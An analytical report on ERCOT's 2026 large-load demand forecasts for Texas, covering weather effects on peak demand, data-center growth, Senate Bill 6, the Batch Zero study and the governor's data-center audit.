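Weather can change peak demand by more than a year's growth does. When ERCOT ran its model for 2025 with the weather of each of the previous 17 years, the modeled peak ranged from 78,594 to 85,006 MW. The days around the 2026 record show the same effect. Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* put the peak on 21 July at 87,533 MW and the next day's at 91,308 MW. Very little of that increase of almost 4 GW can have come from new data centers. S&P Global (2026) reported temperatures of 103 to 104°F in Houston on the day of the record.

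Demand passed the old record on all but five days of August 2026. Wamsted and Feaster found that daily peaks that month averaged 87,810 MW, about 5 GW more than in August 2023, which was part of a very hot summer. The US Energy Information Administration's *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (2026) linked the high demand in late August to sustained heat.

Peak demand can also understate how much power large customers normally use. Grid Status notes that they usually cut their use on hot summer afternoons to avoid the "coincident peak", the moment of highest demand on the whole grid, because their use at that moment affects what they pay for transmission. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT assumed that about 3,700 MW of existing crypto mines would fall to 50% of their normal use in the late afternoon and 15% in the evening. If they did this in July 2026, their demand at the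 peak was roughly 2 to 3 GW below normal.

The provider forecast for 2026 was too high even after allowing for both problems. Hot weather raised actual demand, so the forecast would probably have missed by more in an average summer. And even if all 5.9 GW of large loads that ERCOT had observed running by April had switched off completely on 22 July, adding them back would bring the peak to only 97 GW, 12 GW below the forecast.

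Energy use is a better test of the adjusted forecast than peak demand, because one hot afternoon hardly affects it and data centers run around the clock. The adjusted forecast had annual energy use growing almost 15% between 2025 and 2026, from 486 to 558 terawatt-hours. According to Wamsted and Feaster, demand grew 5.4% in the first nine months of 2026. The final months could narrow the gap, but its size suggests that ERCOT's overall discount was too small for the near term, even if some of the factors behind it reduced the forecast too much.

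Demand so far does not show what will happen by 2030, because most of the disputed load was due in 2027 or later. But the provider forecast of 138 GW for 2027 looks impossible. By April 2026, about 25 GW of large loads had met ERCOT's planning requirements or received approval but were not yet operating. If all of them reached full power by summer 2027 and nothing else changed, the peak would be about 116 GW.

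### How much of the growth came from data centers?

ERCOT has not published a breakdown of the 2026 record. In June, Dan Woodfin, its vice president of system operations, said hot weather, crypto mines and data centers could push demand past 92 GW, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*. He didn't say how much each would add. ERCOT expected large loads to grow by about 1,725 MW between May and September. It also counted 466 MW of new crypto mining since September 2025.

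The peak was 5.6 GW higher than the 2023 record. ERCOT's 2025 forecast has ordinary demand from homes and businesses growing by about 1.2% a year, which would add about 3 GW over three years. As a rough estimate, that leaves 2.5 GW for data centers, crypto mines, other industry and any difference in the weather. Data centers' share could be larger if ordinary demand grew more slowly, but all approved large loads together used 4.145 GW in May, which suggests that it wasn't much larger.

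This is a real increase, but it is small beside the 78 GW of data centers in the provider forecast for 2030.

### The new realization rate

A year after the first discount, ERCOT calculated a new one using newer projects. On 18 May 2026 it asked the PUCT for permission to adjust the preliminary forecast, which showed peaks of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. One of its two options was a new realization rate, the share of requested load that is drawing power by its planned date.

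The sample was the computing loads, such as data centers and crypto mines, that providers had reported in 2025 and expected to start by 1 March 2026. Woodfin told the board in *System Operations Update* (2026) that ERCOT used satellite images, large-load queue records and estimates of grid power flows to check whether each load had started. ERCOT would then have applied the share that had started to all computing loads in the forecast.

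Woodfin's slides and ERCOT's public notice of the filing, *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), describe this method but don't give the rate or the forecast it would have produced. If ERCOT had counted 55.4% of the roughly 250 GW of large loads in its April forecast, the total for 2032 would still have been about 256 GW, nearly three times the 2026 record. To reach the 175 GW that Vegas named in July, ERCOT would have had to count only about 23%.

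Like the old sample, the new one covers projects that were within about a year of starting when providers reported them, which makes it a weaker guide to the 2032 forecast, where most of the load is several years away. ERCOT recommended the other option, a forecast built from the projects that qualify for its new joint study, Batch Zero, and the PUCT agreed in June.

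## Attempts to screen out projects that will not be built

The 2025 discounts reduced every request by the same averages. Since then, Texas has also tried to make developers prove that their projects are real. The first forecast under the new rules was nonetheless higher than any before it. Developers whose projects passed a stricter test in July 2026 requested more than twice the grid's record peak demand.

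### What Senate Bill 6 asks of developers

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in 2025, giving the PUCT authority to write new rules for connecting large loads, according to the Compute Law Blog. Developers must disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in Texas, pay study fees, show that they control the site and make a financial commitment. The utility AEP Texas also asks them to fund construction upfront and say where their power will come from, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

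A utility's officer may not know about a developer's other sites, but the developer does, so disclosure addresses a weakness of officer letters. However, a developer that discloses five similar requests can still keep all five open, even if it plans to build only one.

A developer can show site control without owning or leasing the land. In slides for the PUCT, ERCOT (2026) accepted option agreements as proof, along with deeds and leases. An option agreement lets a developer buy land later without obliging it to, so a speculator could hold options on several sites for much less than the land would cost.

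The security requirement is probably the harder test to pass. The PUCT proposed that developers post $50,000 per megawatt, according to the Compute Law Blog. At that rate, a developer that requested 500 MW at each of five sites but planned to build at only one would have to post $125 million instead of $25 million. A land speculator with no tenant would struggle to raise even the $25 million, but a large technology company could afford to post security for all five sites and reserve more power than it needs.

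### The forecasting rule and the 368 GW forecast

The PUCT approved a separate rule for forecasts, 16 TAC 25.370, on 6 February 2026. Under it, transmission providers report large loads that meet the conditions in a compliance plan ERCOT filed in January, and they must attach a notarized attestation (ERCOT, 2026). These conditions don't apply to medium loads (25 to 75 MW), which providers can still report under the older definition of Substantiated Load, which an officer letter satisfies.

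ERCOT can also adjust the total, but it has to ask the PUCT first, and the public has 14 days to comment. This is why ERCOT published a number it didn't believe. It received the providers' data by 1 April and filed the preliminary forecast on 15 April, leaving the correction to a later proceeding. ERCOT said in its announcement that the forecast was "not a prediction of what will be built".

The forecast peak for 2029 was 278,003 MW, about 81 GW higher than in the provider forecast a year earlier. Based on Vegas's figure of more than 250 GW, large loads make up at least two-thirds of the 367,790 MW forecast for 2032. ERCOT (2026) put data centers' share of the queue at nearly 90%. If their share of the large loads in the forecast is the same, they account for at least 220 GW.

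The forecast rose after a law meant to screen requests, partly because the queue more than doubled between October and April, before stricter tests for joining a study took effect in July. The conditions in the forecasting rule also seem to have been easy to meet, since ERCOT apparently had no study for at least half of the large load that providers reported.

The projects that meet Senate Bill 6's requirements still represent a large amount of demand. One utility, AEP Texas, said in its first-quarter results that it had 41 GW of compliant load under contract through 2030, according to Data Center Frontier. That is almost half of ERCOT's record peak demand. AEP warned that the timing would depend on available resources.

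### The correction ERCOT chose

In May, ERCOT proposed two possible corrections, a new realization rate and a forecast built from Batch Zero projects. It preferred the Batch Zero forecast, although that would not be ready until mid-August. In its notice, ERCOT argued that the Batch Zero study was a firmer starting point because it would lead to an "actionable" transmission plan, and that the industry had examined the study's criteria more closely than those behind the April forecast.

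Batch Zero also produces a list of sites, an advantage that ERCOT's notice doesn't mention. A realization rate reduces the total without identifying which projects will fail, so planners using one still don't know where to build.

The PUCT chose Batch Zero in June. According to ERCOT (2026), the PUCT also let ERCOT skip two planning reports for the year, the 2026 Regional Transmission Plan and the May edition of the reserve report. The May edition would have been delayed until September or October, shortly before the regular December edition. The commissioners accepted less planning information for a year to avoid basing it on 368 GW.

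### How Batch Zero works

In Batch Zero, ERCOT studies all eligible projects together instead of one at a time and divides the available grid capacity among them. The PUCT approved the rules on 18 June 2026. ERCOT planned the main steps in June and revised them in August.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 10 July 2026 | Deadline for technical models and for applications as base load |
| 24 July 2026 | Deadline for applications as studied load |
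| 3 September 2026 | ERCOT issues conditional classifications, four weeks late |
| 10 December 2026 | ERCOT reports on whether projects meet the entry tests |
| 9 April 2027 | ERCOT delivers the study results |
| June 2027 | Developers post financial security and prove site control |
| Fall 2027 | ERCOT publishes the final transmission plan |

To enter, a project needs an earlier study that ERCOT accepts and a dynamic model, a technical description of how the site will behave on the grid. ERCOT then puts it in one of three classes:

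- Base load keeps the capacity that earlier studies assigned to it.
- Studied load has no guaranteed capacity. It may receive all it asked for, receive part of it or have to wait for a later batch.
- Excluded load must wait for a later batch.

The proof a developer must provide to qualify for base load depends on which of several routes it uses. Some developers must declare that they have ordered equipment with a delivery time of at least 18 months, told the utility to start building the connection, and signed binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor. They may also have to confirm who will use the data center. These tests are much closer to evidence of construction than an officer letter. But the developer meets most of them by signing a legal declaration, and ERCOT sees the contracts only if it asks.

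According to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), the study will assign each project an amount of power for every year from 2028 to 2032. Developers will know how much power they can get and what it will cost before they have to commit. Those that drop out in June 2027 will do so before ERCOT completes its transmission plan.

### How many projects passed

In August Vegas showed legislators a preliminary count of which projects were eligible as of 28 July.

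| Status | Projects | Requested load (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Left out, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
| Total | 688 | 498 |

The tests removed 59% of the requested load, almost all of it for lack of a study. The average request among projects eligible as studied load was about 900 MW, twice the average for base load. Base load also includes sites already running, so not all of the 65 GW is new demand.

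About 225 GW of projects had a qualifying study in July, including those that failed to submit a model. In April, only about 125 GW had got past the first stage of the queue. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a study, but it also seems likely that developers hurried to finish studies before the deadline. If so, the test selected developers who could move quickly, not necessarily those with a customer.

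The consultancy Enverus had expected far fewer projects to qualify. In June it estimated that Batch Zero would include 55 projects with 21.7 GW and would probably defer another 62 with 37 GW (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). ERCOT's preliminary count of eligible load was more than nine times as high, partly because Enverus examined only 197 projects. Enverus also considered Batch Zero a "stringent" test of readiness. If so, many of the projects ERCOT found eligible may still drop out.

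The count for July was provisional. On 3 September ERCOT told utilities how it had classified each project, but a project could still lose its place if it failed verification or if errors in its model were not corrected. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) doesn't give the megawatts in each class. The law firm Baker Botts warned in *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) that a developer whose project was moved from base load to studied load had only three business days to dispute the decision.

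Only about 18% of the 290 models that ERCOT had reviewed by 20 August were acceptable at first. Developers have 24 days to fix any problems, so failing the first review is weak evidence that a project isn't real.

### What forecast would these projects produce?

ERCOT does not yet have a final list of projects for its adjusted forecast, but the July count allows a rough estimate. Without large loads, the 2026 peak would have been about 87 GW. If that demand grows by 1.2% a year, it will reach about 94 GW in 2032. The next table adds the eligible projects, assuming they all open by then and draw their full requested power at the peak.

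| Large loads counted | Estimated 2032 peak (GW) |
| --- | --- |
| Base load only | 159 |
| Base load and undecided projects | 184 |
| All eligible projects | 298 |

Vegas's July figure of about 175 GW, roughly double the old record, lies between the first two estimates, though this may be a coincidence. *Texas power demand could double with data center surge* (Webb, 2026) reported that ERCOT also warned legislators of reliability risks if the mix of power plants doesn't change.

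The official forecast will depend mainly on how ERCOT treats studied load. In its August slides, ERCOT referred to incorporating "verified Batch Zero base loads" and didn't mention other loads. Counting only base load would give a forecast near Vegas's figure. Counting all eligible load at full size would leave the forecast at about 300 GW, which is hardly more believable than the April number.

ERCOT may later base its forecast on the amounts it assigns to the load it has studied. Those amounts depend on how much power the lines can carry, so the forecast would then show how much demand the grid can serve, which might be less than developers want. This would help in deciding when a site can connect, but planners who want to know how many more lines Texas needs would still have to look at the requests that ERCOT turned down or reduced.

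### The governor's audit

On 3 August 2026, four days before ERCOT was due to classify the projects, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the PUCT to audit data centers before any more could move forward. Projects that failed to meet state requirements would "be denied connection to the Texas grid", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT said the same day that it would miss the classification deadline.

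The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it was at first unclear whether the order covered the whole queue of about 474 GW. ERCOT officials later told the PUCT that they would audit 250 to 300 projects totaling about 200 GW of demand, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026). So the audit covers the projects that had already passed the most tests, and the rest of the queue stays out of Batch Zero anyway.

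Abbott wanted to know who owns the projects, what public incentives they receive, how much power and water they will need, and how they will affect nearby communities. ERCOT divided the work into an eligibility check, which determines whether each project in Batch Zero meets the entry tests, and a separate community review, which covers the wider questions and includes medium loads. In September ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers.

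Only the eligibility check bears directly on the forecast. ERCOT can request purchase orders, construction contracts and bank statements to support developers' declarations, and it can inspect some sites where developers want power before April 2027. A project loses its place if its developer doesn't respond or it fails the check. However, ERCOT's slides list no additional evidence for developers' disclosures of similar requests. The check for duplicate requests, which were one of the main reasons to distrust the forecasts, still relies largely on developers' honesty.

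ERCOT senior vice president Chad Seely said the grid operator had already planned a similar check during the Batch Zero study, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. For the forecast, then, the order mostly made the check happen earlier. It also led ERCOT to pause final approval for large data centers and crypto mines, which held up 17 sites that had completed every other step and were due to connect by the end of 2026. Their planned demand over five years was 6,608 MW, more than all the large loads that ERCOT had observed running in April.

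On 20 August, the PUCT limited the delay by letting projects that had been conditionally classed as base load enter ERCOT's quarterly stability studies. Otherwise, some sites due to connect in early 2027 would have missed their dates only because the audit was unfinished.

The audit also delayed the forecast meant to replace the 368 GW figure. ERCOT recommended waiting for the final classification of base load and warned that the December reserve report could be late too. It planned to file both audit reports on 10 December and discuss them with the PUCT a week later. The results had not been released as of 7 December, according to The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026).

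### Do the tests measure the right thing?

A developer with land, money and signed contracts is probably ready to build, but its data center may use much less power than it requested. The sites that ERCOT measured for its 2025 discount drew about half of what they had requested. Senate Bill 6 and Batch Zero do little to correct this, because most of their tests check whether a site will open. A developer that requests 500 MW and uses 250 MW can pass all of them.

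ERCOT could correct for this by combining the two methods it presented as alternatives in May. It could use Batch Zero to decide which projects to count and measured consumption to estimate how much power each will draw. Engineers may still need to build the local connection for the full contracted amount, but ERCOT doesn't have to assume in a reserve report that every site uses all of it at once.

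Strict tests can also exclude real demand. The 315 projects without a qualifying study may include serious ones that applied late. Of the 41 requests for exceptions that ERCOT received in July, 21 were for waivers of the study requirement, and ERCOT didn't plan to advance any of these. A forecast for 2032 that counts only Batch Zero projects would also leave out data centers that developers haven't proposed yet. Planners would then learn about new demand too late to build for it, which is the problem House Bill 5066 was meant to solve.

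The excluded projects can apply again when ERCOT opens the next batch in summer 2027, so most lose about a year. That delay is serious for a data center that takes two or three years to build but minor for a project due in 2032. The order of steps in Batch Zero also addresses much of the complaint behind House Bill 5066. ERCOT studies the lines before developers make their final commitment and completes the plan afterward, so it can start planning early without making other customers pay for lines to sites whose developers have dropped out.

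Some developers can connect before the new lines are ready by building their own power plants, which reduces the grid capacity they need, or by letting ERCOT cut their consumption when local lines are full. A developer that needs power soon and has a real customer has good reason to accept these terms.
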